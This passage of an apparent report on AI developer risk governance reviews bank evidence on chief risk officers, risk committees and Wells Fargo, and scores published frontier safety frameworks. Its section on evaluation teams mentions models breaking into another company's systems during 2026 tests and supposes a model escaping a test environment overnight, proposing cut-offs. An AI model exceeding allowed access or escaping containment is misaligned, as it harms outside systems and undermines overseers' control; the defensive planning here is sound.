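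The risk function may not have caused these results. A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful CRO and avoid risky business, in which case it might have been just as safe without the CRO. Consistent with this explanation, the banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk functions more than others afterwards, although they had the most to learn. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, and the link between risk functions and tail risk remained.

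A bank's culture can also change, as when a new chief executive cuts risk and promotes the CRO in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. A higher predicted index was also linked to lower tail risk. But this method works only if the other banks' changes had no other connection with the bank's later risk, and banks of similar size often share supervisors and markets. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole link, but they admit that the effects of risk appetite and stronger risk management are very difficult to separate.

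The study also doesn't show which component of the index an AI developer should copy. When the economists replaced the index with the CRO's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight, neither had a significant link with tail risk once they compared each bank with itself over time. They cite earlier work by Keys and colleagues, who found fewer mortgage defaults at lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay. That is also a correlation, and it isn't enough reason to give a CRO a large raise.

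### Does it matter whom the CRO reports to?

The index leaves out the CRO's reporting line. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared how 372 US banks were governed in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. The average bank's shares lost 38%, and banks with a CRO on the executive board did no better than others.

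The economists had data on reporting lines for only 85 banks, most of them larger ones. The CRO reported directly to the board at seven and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had neither arrangement. Before the crisis, most banks had no CRO, only a head of risk who usually reported to the chief financial officer.

After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, Aebi and colleagues found that banks with a direct reporting line to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than the 72 other banks. Those with a reporting line to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. The 52-point gap is too large to be a believable effect of the reporting line alone. In groups this small, a single bank can change the result. If one of the six had lost 95% of its value instead of 25%, the group's average would have been almost 12 points lower.

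The banks may also have differed in ways the economists could not measure, and the economists found no statistical method to correct for this. They judged the banks by share returns and profits, so a bank could do well by being lucky with its risks. The study is weak evidence in favour of a reporting line to the board. It has no separate category for a CRO who reports to both the board and the chief executive, an arrangement the Federal Reserve now requires.

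In the same data, banks with a board risk committee had lower returns during the crisis, but the gap shrank the more often the committee met. In the economists' basic calculation, it disappeared at between six and seven meetings a year, while the average committee met about four times. This too is only a correlation, but it fits the suspicion that a committee that exists mainly in name achieves little.

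### Banks that the law forced to add a risk function

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, provided something closer to an experiment. Under the act and its rules, publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a board risk committee by 2015, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer (CRO). Many banks already met these requirements. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared those banks with the ones that had to change, using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

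They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in risk at banks forced to adopt) − (change in risk at banks that had already adopted)

Subtracting one group's change in risk from the other's removes any effect that a calmer economy had equally on both. Risk fell in both groups after 2010, but it fell no further at the banks that had to add a committee than at the comparison banks. At the banks that had to appoint a CRO, it fell less than at the comparison banks, and the economists' estimate implies that the appointments raised risk by 23% of the typical level.

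That estimate is weak evidence that CROs increase risk. Only four banks had to appoint a CRO, and risk had risen more during the crisis at the comparison banks. In a hypothetical example, the crisis pushes daily price movements up to 3.0% at the comparison banks and 2.4% at the other four, and both groups later return to 1.8%. The falls are 1.2 and 0.6 points, so the estimated effect of CROs would be a 0.6-point increase in risk, even though both groups ended at the same level. The actual estimate also lost its statistical significance when the economists left out 2008 and 2009.

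They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, which should be alike except for the legal requirement. They again found no significant effect of a risk committee. Only three usable banks were near the $50 billion threshold, too few to test the effect of a CRO. Their published article, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, also finds no evidence of a causal effect from either requirement.

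The study deals with causation better than the earlier ones, but its samples are tiny. Only fourteen banks had to add a committee, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong a risk function was, and by their broad definition every bank in their sample had a CRO by 2008. Balasubramanyan and colleagues recorded only whether a bank had an executive with "risk" in the job title, so a bank could meet that test with a CRO who had no influence. Berg's study, which tested the effect of a specific power to refuse loans, produced a much clearer result than either.

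The banks that had to change were also unusual, because they had chosen not to have these functions when they were free to decide. Drexel University's LeBow College of Business summary of the research, *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), suggests that the banks with most to gain may already have had a committee and a CRO. Dodd-Frank also introduced stress tests and other rules at about the same time. If these caused most of the fall in risk, a new committee had less risk left to reduce. The remaining possibility is that the link Ellul and Yerramilli found is mostly not causal, and that cautious banks prefer to have strong risk functions.

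The most recent study, *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026), separates banks that chose to have a risk committee from banks that were required to have one. It used data from 2003 to 2018 and found no fall in risk at banks that adopted a committee because of Dodd-Frank. Banks that chose to have one had smaller losses on their worst days, although their share prices were more volatile overall. Those whose committees had more expertise in risk also had fewer bad assets and earned more for the risk they took. But having a committee in 2006 did not help large banks through the financial crisis.

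Stulz and colleagues argue that a simple lender can judge its risks from its accounts, which the audit committee already checks, while a large bank that trades derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets) needs risk measures that accountants do not produce and a specialised committee to check them. An AI developer is more like the large bank, since accounts do not measure how well a model can break into computers. Banks that saw no need for a risk committee did not benefit from one, but this is therefore weak evidence against having one at an AI developer.

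The economists also interviewed the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees, each for more than an hour, and concluded that the committees actively monitor managers rather than just approve their proposals, but that tasks required by regulators take up much of the committees' time. The chairs were describing their own work, so they had a reason to make it sound useful. Their complaint about time is more convincing, and lawmakers who write rules for AI developers should take it seriously.

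### When better risk management leads to more risk

Stulz and colleagues point out that a board may reasonably take more risk when it trusts its risk reports. At an AI developer, a good central risk team could give executives the confidence to release a more dangerous model. That may be fine if the safeguards have actually improved. But a company without a firm risk tolerance may take on enough new risk to offset the whole improvement, leaving outsiders no safer.

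In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) report that many banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives soared after they appointed CROs. They suggest that the new CROs saw derivatives as a way to maximise profit for a given amount of risk, and that other managers became less careful once the bank had a CRO. In a University of Toronto article about the research, Pernell explains that the appointment signalled that someone else was already dealing with risk.

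Both explanations are plausible, but hiring a CRO may not have caused the increase in derivatives trading, since a bank that plans to trade more derivatives has a good reason to hire a CRO first. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses have stronger risk functions. Derivatives are also an imperfect measure of risk because banks use some of them to protect against losses. Still, the dangers in both explanations are further reasons to keep the head of product responsible for the product's risks and to keep the CRO's pay independent of launches.

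### The case against the three lines model, and the replies

The bank studies concern the CRO and the board's committee, not the three lines model as a whole. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, knew of no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk to an acceptable level, keeps the board aware of the main risks, and helps a company comply with rules on risk.

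There is some evidence that internal audit reduces risk. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, Carcello and colleagues compared business units that had been audited with units in the same company that had not. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk, but they may have wanted to believe the audit helped after the work they put into it. A Danish study of 500 large companies linked first-line and second-line practices to better financial performance, but that doesn't show whether these practices prevent harm.

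The model's popularity is weak evidence that it reduces risk. In one survey, 75% of internal auditors reported that their organisation followed the model, but the survey excluded those who did not know it, so the true share was probably lower. Companies may also adopt the model because regulators recommend it or competitors use it. When Schuett wrote, none of the big technology companies mentioned the model in their filings with the US securities regulator, and the AI laboratories did not appear to use it either.

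Schuett reviews criticisms made in 2015 by Arndorfer and Minto, who argued that business units have little reason to limit risks because they earn money by taking them. *The three lines of defence*, an editorial on the trade news site Risk.net, reports that some bank risk managers got a half-hearted response when they asked senior managers to assess their own units' risks. A company can change how it pays those managers, but the three lines of defence model does not require it to.

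Arndorfer and Minto also thought that the second line was often too close to the people who make the profits, and too unskilled to challenge them. According to the editorial, risk managers who stay too far from the business also become wary of helping it solve problems. Board control over the CRO's pay and dismissal partly addresses the problem of closeness. Lack of skill is harder to fix at an AI developer, where the people best able to judge a safeguard are often the ones who built it. The third line has a similar weakness, because the quality of an audit depends on the individual auditor.

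Another criticism is that three lines give a false sense of security. The regulation scholars Davies and Zhivitskaya write that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". If one careful reviewer catches 80% of dangerous faults, three equally careful reviewers working independently would miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if each relies on the other two and catches only 40%, the three together would miss 0.6³, or 21.6%, slightly more than the 20% a single careful reviewer would miss.

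Three independent reviewers do worse than one only if they become severely careless. A more likely problem is that they are not independent. If the product division runs a test badly and the central risk team and the auditors both rely on it, all three will miss the same fault. Giving reviewers direct access to the original data therefore improves safety more than adding a fourth reviewer who reads the same summary.

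Some critics want to add to the three lines of defence. Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line, made up of supervisors and external auditors who work closely with internal audit. Davies and Zhivitskaya replied that more lines would overcomplicate the model. Others already find three too slow and expensive. According to the Risk.net editorial, the same senior risk managers at a London conference called the model both "perfect" and "hugely flawed".

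Schuett takes the criticisms seriously but thinks they do not discredit the whole model, which has improved over the years. He considers past scandals weak evidence against it because the companies may have implemented it badly. This reply is fair in any single case, but if defenders use it every time, the model becomes impossible to refute. To test the model, researchers would have to rate how well companies had implemented it before anything went wrong, then see which of them got into trouble. Ellul and Yerramilli did this for part of the model by comparing banks' scores from 2005 and 2006 with how the banks fared in the crisis.

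### Could economists repeat these studies on AI developers?

There are too few AI developers, and severe incidents are too rare, for a comparison of companies to show whether strong central risk teams prevent such incidents. Suppose a strong team cut a developer's yearly chance of a severe incident from 1% to 0.5%, which would be a very large benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 4,700 company-years of data with such a team and as many without. With twelve developers, six of which had strong teams, collecting this data would take almost 800 years.

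Researchers could instead measure things that happen often, such as how many days it takes to report a safeguard's failure to executives, or how many risky changes the central risk team finds before launch. They could get results within a year or two, but they would have to assume that faster reporting leads to fewer disasters, which is likely though hard to prove.

The bank studies also measure harm by share prices and profits, while the harm from an AI model may fall mostly on people outside the company. Even proof that CROs protect shareholders would not show that they protect anyone else.

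### What AI experts thought in 2023

The most direct evidence about AI developers is a survey of opinion. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society, 51 of whom replied. They rated 50 statements about what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work.

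On average, survey respondents agreed with all 50 statements, including that AI companies should have a chief risk officer, an enterprise risk management framework, an internal audit team and a board risk committee. Support was highest for practices closer to the technology, with 98% agreeing at least somewhat that developers should assess risks before deployment, test models for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit them.

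The 2023 survey found support for the main parts of a bank-style risk structure among AI experts, some of whom worked at the companies concerned, but it cannot show that the structure works. The researchers chose whom to invite, and experts who favour stronger safety measures may have been more likely to reply. Many respondents probably knew more about testing models than about a CRO's work. They could also agree with all 50 statements without having to choose between them, whereas a company has to decide which to pay for first.

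## How the team works with research and product teams

A company that sets up a central risk team must decide where the team's staff work and whom they report to. They can all work in one central department, or they can work inside the research and product divisions and report either to the heads of those divisions or to the chief risk officer (CRO).

### One question and one finding under three arrangements

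Suppose a product manager at the example company wants the coding tool to keep working overnight with no user watching. On Monday she asks whether the tool needs a new attack simulation first. The same day, a routine batch of simulated attacks shows that the tool's filter stops only 74% of attacks that hide a request inside a long file, below the 80% minimum in the risk register. Four other products use the same filter.

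If all risk staff sit in the centre, the product manager sends her question to a shared inbox. The analyst who picks it up has never used the tool and asks for a description. The analyst answers yes the following Monday, but the engineers have already built the feature, so the product manager may not ask next time. The centre learns of the failed simulation on day 20, when the monthly data arrives. But the analyst then tells the CRO the same day, and nobody in the product division can edit the message.

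If the product division employs its own risk analysts, an analyst at the next desk answers the question within an hour. She also sees the 74% result on the first day and tells her boss, the head of product, on the second. He reasonably asks her to check it and assigns an engineer to the filter. But the CRO hears nothing until the quarterly report, which mentions "filter improvements under way", and the other four product teams may never hear about the result.

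An analyst who sits in the product division but reports to the CRO can reply just as quickly. She tells the head of product about the failure on day 1 and the CRO on day 2, and by day 3 the central team has asked the other four teams to run the same simulation. She waits a day before telling the CRO so that the head of product has time to add an explanation, but the head of product cannot stop the message.

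| | All staff in the centre | Staff answer to the business unit | Embedded staff answer to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager gets an answer | Day 8 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Analyst sees the failed simulation | Day 20 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Head of product hears | Day 21 | Day 2 | Day 1 |
| CRO hears | Day 20 | End of the quarter, in softened form | Day 2 |
| Other teams with the same filter hear | Day 22 | Perhaps never | Day 3 |

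Direct access to test results would let a purely central team see the failure on day 1 too. It would not help with the product manager's question, because her plan for the tool is not in any log yet. Embedded staff can still be shut out, because engineers may stop inviting them to meetings if they report to the CRO.

### Wells Fargo: risk staff who answered to the business

The times in the table are invented, but the middle column resembles what happened at the US bank Wells Fargo. Branch staff were under heavy pressure to meet sales goals. They sold customers products they did not need, and in some cases opened accounts without permission. Between January 2011 and March 2016 the bank dismissed about 5,300 people for such violations. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors produced with help from the law firm Shearman & Sterling, draws on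 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents.

Wells Fargo let each division run its own risk management, under the motto "run it like you own it". Its managers believed this had helped the bank get through the 2008 crisis. Claudia Russ Anderson, the risk officer of the branch business, reported primarily to its head, Carrie Tolstedt, and only secondarily to the central risk staff. The bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could raise a problem with other executives and the board, but he could not order a division to change anything.

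In 2012 a regional leader, Lisa Stevens, told Loughlin that the sales goals were unrealistic. In September he called the branch business before the bank's senior risk committee, where its representatives gave a presentation that was full of jargon, contained few figures and didn't mention unauthorised accounts. After Loughlin spoke at a meeting of Stevens's managers the following week, Tolstedt told Stevens to stop talking to him.

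Information about the number of dismissals spread just as slowly. The executive in charge of operational risk, who worked in the centre, knew that the branch business was dismissing about 1,000 people a year over sales practices, but thought this low for a business of that size. Loughlin learned the figure only in April 2014, when he asked for it at a committee meeting. The board's risk committee also asked for the total. After Russ Anderson challenged the investigators' data, the presentation the committee received in May 2015 mentioned 230 dismissals but left out the total, which was 1,327 for 2014 alone.

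The central team also made mistakes. Until 2015 it had nobody responsible for sales practices. In December 2014 Loughlin told the chair of the board's risk committee that there was a "good story" on the subject, and two months later the bank lowered the rating from high to medium in its risk report to the board. He depended on the branch business for much of his information and had come to share its view.

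In 2016 the bank moved 4,100 risk employees from the business units to the central risk organisation and planned to move 1,100 more in 2017. The units' risk officers now answered to the CRO. The bank also abolished product sales goals in its branches and dismissed five senior executives of the branch business for cause.

Wells Fargo's directors concluded that a strong central risk function manages risk best. They had some reason to favour an explanation that mostly blamed managers and structure. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that their report largely ignored the board's central part in the scandal. Tolstedt, on her lawyers' advice, did not give the investigators an interview.

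The timing also casts doubt on the directors' conclusion. Allegations of sales misconduct peaked at the end of 2013 and then fell. The share of new accounts that customers funded rose from below 80% in 2012 to above 95% by 2016. Much of this improvement came before the bank moved its risk staff, while it was easing the sales goals and watching the branches more closely. The case is therefore weak evidence that moving risk staff reduces misconduct, although it is strong evidence that a business unit can keep bad news from the centre if it controls those staff.

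### Experts, facilitators and embedded staff

Even if all risk staff answer to the CRO, the company still has to decide how they should spend their time. Kaplan and Mikes (2012), in *Managing Risks*, describe three roles they observed over ten years of research in companies. They think the right role depends on how fast the risks change and who has the knowledge to judge them. They also criticise regulators for trying to make every risk function alike.

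Independent experts suit long technical projects whose risks change slowly. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a board of engineers from outside each project challenges its design. The board meets only once or twice a year. "We tear each other apart," one member told Kaplan and Mikes about the meetings. Many of the engineers had been top students and had never failed at anything, so they found it hard to imagine how an excellent design could go wrong.

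JPL's board also controls reserves of money and time. It might require 10% to 20% extra for a simple extension of an earlier mission, and 50% to 75% for a component that nobody has yet made work. JPL has postponed or cancelled projects that could not set aside the reserve. An AI developer's central risk team could apply the same rule. If a launch plan allows 20 working days for safety tests and repairs, the team could require a reserve of two to four days for a minor update and ten to fifteen for a new kind of tool. Engineers would then have time to fix a failed safeguard without missing the launch date, and the product manager would have less reason to dispute the test.

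Facilitators suit companies where risks build up gradually from many small decisions and no single department can see them all. The CRO of Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, ran dozens of workshops a year for employees of all ranks. Participants anonymously rated each risk's impact, its likelihood and the strength of existing safeguards from 1 to 5. They then discussed the results and named an owner for each major risk.

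Hydro One also directed hundreds of millions of dollars of investment mainly to the projects that reduced the most risk per dollar. This gave managers who wanted money a reason to reveal their risks. It also gave them a reason to exaggerate, but the risk group brought in technical experts to question their proposals. An AI developer could fund safeguards the same way, so a team that admits its filter is weak would get engineers to fix it.

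Embedded experts suit businesses whose risks can change with a single deal. JP Morgan Private Bank adopted this approach in 2007, with risk managers who worked beside the investment managers and reported both to them and to an independent central function. An investment manager might propose three trades that looked unrelated, and the risk manager would point out that all three added to the same type of risk. One risk manager said that nine times out of ten, the investment manager replied that this was not what they wanted. The two then redesigned the trades. At an AI company, a risk manager and a product team could have the same conversation about three new features that each give a model a little more access to a customer's computer.

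The main danger is that embedded staff come to identify with the team they work in and help make deals instead of questioning them. Kaplan and Mikes make the senior risk officer and the chief executive responsible for preventing this. A company could also move each embedded analyst to another team after about eighteen months, although the analyst would have to learn a new product.

Infosys, an Indian IT company, combined a central team with risk specialists who worked closely with business teams. The specialists handled ordinary cases and passed only exceptions to the central team, for example when a manager wanted to give a financially weak client more time to pay. This keeps the central team small, but the specialists have to recognise exceptions.

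These are mostly success stories, and Kaplan and Mikes do not compare them with companies that used the same roles and failed. They also praise JPMorgan Chase for its strong risk management, though traders in a different part of the bank lost more than $6 billion that same year. Their argument about the speed of change is still persuasive, and it suggests that an AI developer needs all three roles. A board of experts could review the plan for each large training run. Workshops could reveal risks that build up slowly, such as a fifth product coming to depend on the same filter. Embedded analysts could work with the product and research teams that give models new tools every week.

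### Why some risk managers had influence

Risk managers in the right place may still be ignored. For *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, Mikes (2011) conducted 75 interviews at two large banks, which she calls Fraser Bank and Goethebank, and 53 more at five others.

Fraser Bank's risk team tried to measure everything. It calculated how much capital each division needed to cover its risks, and the bank judged divisions partly by their profit relative to that capital. The team came to think that its method underestimated the risks of some divisions, and proposed a new one. The fastest-growing division, which also made the largest profit, said the new method would assign it far too much capital. It attacked the method as unusual and accused the team's head of a personal vendetta. He could not understand why his own bank did not accept a method he had presented at industry conferences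 as leading-edge. After two years of argument, he and his team left.

His successor had a doctorate in physics and came from the division that had defeated him. The successor asked for a steering group that included the most powerful divisions, and it agreed on a method close to the industry average. Every division would need somewhat more capital, but none faced a radical change, and support was unanimous. Mikes treats this as a success for a team that had learned to handle office politics, and the team gained lasting influence over how the bank measured performance and paid its staff. But support may also have been unanimous because the new method required little that the strongest division objected to. Similarly, if every product team at an AI developer readily accepts a new safety threshold, the threshold may require too little of them.

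Goethebank's CRO had only about 30 staff at headquarters, but he set the agenda for the executive board's monthly risk committee. He and his colleagues treated risk figures as signs of a trend and relied more on judgement. In the bank's insurance division, the risk committees spent 15 to 30 minutes of each meeting on figures and 45 to 90 minutes on a special topic that line managers presented. The director of operational risk had spent much of his career in operations, and he worked with the business units in a way that encouraged them to report their losses to him.

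This influence had limits. In 2002, Goethebank's risk staff noticed that the risk in the insurance division's shares was increasing, but the bank acted only after losses appeared in its accounts. Its top managers may also have been unusually willing to listen because they were recovering from earlier strategic mistakes.

Reporting quickly also helped. At another of the banks, the CRO received a list every morning of the nine largest positions that could cost the bank half a billion in a quarter. The figures had not yet gone through the bank's formal price checks, which took too long to be useful in a crisis. He accepted that some might be wrong, and Mikes found that having the figures early gave the CRO a voice in the board's discussions. A central risk team at an AI developer could likewise report a rough test result the day it arrives, mark it as unchecked, and correct it later.

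The risk officers at two other banks only measured risk and left strategy to others. When their banks lost heavily in the financial crisis, they could say that the decisions had not been theirs. One recalled that nobody had been imaginative enough about what could go wrong. An AI risk team that reports test scores but won't discuss what they mean for a release could avoid blame in the same way, but it would be fairly useless.

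*How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) compares two British banks, which it calls Saxon and Anglo. Their risk managers had equal influence on paper, but Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the company, while few people outside risk management noticed Anglo's. Saxon's risk managers looked for new problems they could help with and built tools such as a quarterly risk report. They took advice from business managers on these tools but kept control of the design, and they made sure everyone could understand the results. Anglo's risk managers did only some of these things well.

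*How do risk managers become influential?* (2014), a five-year study of two UK banks by the same three researchers, also emphasises the tools that risk managers make, as well as their personal connections with decision makers. At the example company, such a tool could be a one-page form that a product manager fills in when a feature gives a model new access. Product managers are more likely to answer the questions properly if they help to word them. The central risk team should still decide which answers trigger a new test. All of this research explains who gets heard at banks, but it does not show that the banks with influential risk managers lost less money.

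### When the people under review know the most

The researchers who built an AI model usually know more about it than anyone whose job is to challenge them. Such advisers can fare badly, as did earlier "responsible AI" staff, who worked on fairness and other ethical problems at technology companies. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews, mostly with people who did or had done this work at companies with roughly 6,000 or more employees.

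Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics staff but did not have to follow their advice. They often consulted the ethics staff after training a model and shortly before launch, when changes were hardest. Some tried to hand all the ethical work to the ethics staff, although only the product team understood the model. Outside researchers had repeatedly criticised one large technology company's algorithms for racial bias. A director there said that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because launches already went through a review and problems rarely surfaced.

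Managers also asked for proof that ethics staff could seldom provide. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that the company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by reducing engagement. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Frequent reorganisations made the work harder. The same intern had three bosses in three months, and other staff lost relationships that had taken a long time to build. Some staff learned to avoid the word "ethics" and offered to help make a better product instead.

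The study's participants were frustrated with their employers, and many others whom Ali and colleagues approached declined to take part. The study also predates the safety frameworks that leading AI developers now publish, and it is more about fairness than catastrophe. But an adviser who depends on goodwill will have much the same trouble whatever the subject. Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

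The central risk team needs enough knowledge to use its authority well. The cheapest way to provide that knowledge is direct access to test results and incident logs, but this exposes confidential information to more people and gives a small team far more data than it can read. Engineers may also start to discuss failures in private messages instead of the official log. The team can discourage this by not treating every log entry as an accusation.

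Rotating researchers into the risk team brings in people who know how the tests work and where colleagues cut corners. The research division loses a skilled person for a year or two, and that person may go easy on a former manager who could be their boss again. The company can reduce this risk by agreeing on their next job before the rotation starts and by not letting them review the team they will join.

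Evaluators of its own let the central risk team repeat tests instead of just reading about them. They are expensive to hire, and they duplicate some of the research division's work. However, they don't have to repeat everything. Suppose the research division runs forty safety tests a year and three contain a serious mistake. If the central evaluators repeat eight tests chosen at random, they have about a 50% chance of including at least one of the three:

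1 − (32 × 31 × 30) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.50

If they repeat sixteen, the chance is about 80%. They can do better by concentrating on tests that only just passed and those where a mistake would do the most harm. Researchers will probably also take more care if they know somebody may repeat their work.

Outside experts have no career to protect inside the company, and they may have seen how other developers solve the same problem. But they need access to company secrets and weeks to learn its systems, and by then the model may have changed. They may also hope for another contract, so the CRO should choose them and receive their findings directly. Otherwise, the head of research could hire only lenient reviewers.

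The example company should start with direct access and two or three evaluators, and save the outside experts for risks where a mistake could kill people. Rotation is worth adding once the research division is large enough to spare someone good. If the division sends only people it wants to get rid of, rotation will leave the central risk team worse off.

### Evaluation teams also create risk

The people who test models for dangerous abilities can cause harm themselves. Several incidents in 2026 arose during safety evaluations, including one in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. To find out what a model can do, evaluators may switch off its safeguards, give it tools and ask it to attack something, which may make it the most dangerous system in the company for a few hours.

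Evaluators take risks as well as provide information about them, so somebody outside their team has to challenge their plans. For example, an evaluator with two weeks until a launch may leave the internet connection on during a test because that makes the test easier to run.

Before a risky test, the evaluators should write down what the model can reach, which passwords it can find, who is watching and how they will stop the test. Suppose a hacking test runs overnight and the model finds a way out of the test environment at 2 a.m. If the evaluators first read the logs at 9 a.m., the model will have had seven hours on the open internet. An automatic cut-off that ends the test at the first unexpected connection reduces this to seconds. The evaluators should also write down whom to call at another company if the model reaches that company's computers.

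The central risk team can challenge these plans independently when the safety research team runs the test, but not when its own evaluators do, because the CRO would then be both taking the risk and judging it. The simplest solution is for central evaluators to work only in an environment that the security team operates, with the head of security as the risk owner for anything that gets out. Internal audit can check from time to time that both teams follow this rule.

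### Dividing the tasks

The table shows how the example company could divide the work. The risk owner makes the everyday decisions, and disagreements go through the escalation process described earlier.

| Task | Risk owner | What the other teams do | What the central risk team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a more capable model | Head of research | Security protects the weights; product describes the planned uses | Has experts review the plan; agrees in advance on the test points |
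| Run a dangerous test | Head of research, or head of security if central staff run it | Security isolates the model and can cut the connection; legal advises on contact with outside systems | Challenges the plan, unless its own staff run the test |
| Give a product a new tool or permission | Head of product | Research tests the changed product; security reviews the access; legal checks the customer terms | Embedded analyst judges whether the old test still applies |
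| Respond to a failed safeguard | Head of product | Research repairs the filter; security looks for attackers who used the gap | Finds other products with the same filter; updates the register; tells the executives |
| Report an incident to the authorities | Head of the division where it happened | Legal interprets the duty and files the report; security and research supply the facts | Compares the report with the original logs |

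The legal team should not decide how serious a risk is. At Wells Fargo, the lawyers who dealt with dismissed employees judged the sales problem largely by the cost of the lawsuits. When one of them asked for the total in 2013, the cases from the previous year and a half had settled for less than $1 million. Wells Fargo's directors later found that this focus on measurable costs had led the legal department to miss a breakdown across the bank. If an AI developer's lawyers judged near misses by their likely legal cost, they would rate most of them as not serious, because most would have no legal cost.

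Security staff run many of the safeguards against theft, so they should not be the only ones who judge them. The central risk team should arrange for someone outside the security staff to attack those safeguards at least once a year, and the result should go to the head of research and the CRO at the same time.

Each task also needs a named owner and a deputy. When the company reorganises, the central risk team should confirm the new names on the day the change takes effect. The previous owner should stay responsible until the new one has accepted the task in writing.

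## What AI developers have in place

By the end of 2025, twelve AI developers had published safety frameworks, as they had pledged to do at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, compared each framework with the practices that Campos and colleagues recommend and found that none committed to a full central risk team. Campos and Papadatos worked on both papers, so they were partly grading companies against their own proposal. But in February 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also recommended that developers have a central risk team.

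### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The SaferAI review uses 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. Each criterion has seven possible scores. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention the subject, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail and 100% for an exemplary commitment, with 10% and 90% available for finer distinctions near the two ends. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". One or more researchers scored each framework, and two others checked the results. SaferAI published the reasons for all 780 scores.

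Only one criterion covers whether the company has an established central risk function. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), an earlier round of scores on the same criteria, gives the weights. The central risk team was one of six equally weighted criteria in a subgroup that made up a fifth of the governance score, and governance makes up a quarter of the total. With these weights, the criterion counts for 1/6 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/120, or about 0.8%, of the overall score. Readers can therefore tell almost nothing from a company's overall score about whether it has a central risk team.

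| Company | Central risk team | Executive risk officer | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 75% | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 0% | 25% | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 25% | 25% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 0% | 23% | 16% |
| Amazon | 0% | 0% | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 15% | 21% |
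| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 20% | 18% |

No company scored above zero on both the central risk team and the executive risk officer. Anthropic's framework gives one officer wide powers but no central team to lead, and an officer without staff cannot repeat a doubtful test. NVIDIA's framework mentions risk teams but no executive in charge of them. A team without an executive may have nobody senior enough to take its objection to the chief executive.

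NVIDIA, best known for its chips, got 50% for mentioning "teams tasked with risk management that have the authority and expertise to intervene". That score looks generous, because it is unclear from the phrase how many teams there are, whom they report to or who combines their findings. Naver, a South Korean internet company, got 25% for a "risk management working group". Magic, which builds AI for programming, got 10% for an internal team that would test for dangerous abilities. Such a team is closer to a safety research team than to a central risk team.

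Governance is also the area where companies lag furthest behind the best of their peers. A developer that copied the highest-scoring practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, while the median is 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers could adopt governance practices from older industries now, whereas good methods for estimating AI risk may not exist yet. Their suggestion is persuasive because G42's committee of risk officers, OpenAI's advisory group and OpenAI's board committee each scored 90%, and none of them required a scientific breakthrough. But the best score for a central risk team among the twelve companies is NVIDIA's 50%, so a developer that wants a complete example will have to look at a bank.

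### Published promises and actual practice

The scores measure what companies have promised in public, so they can overstate or understate what companies actually do. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report these results. SaferAI's researchers read only the frameworks, so a company gets no credit for a team it does not describe there. OpenAI scored 0% for a central risk team although it had set up a team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks.

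They also scored whether a process exists rather than how good it is, so a company could score well by appointing a risk officer who has never challenged anyone. Balasubramanyan and colleagues had the same problem when they counted job titles at banks. The review also discloses a conflict of interest. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came second on governance. The reasons for each score are public, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its place.

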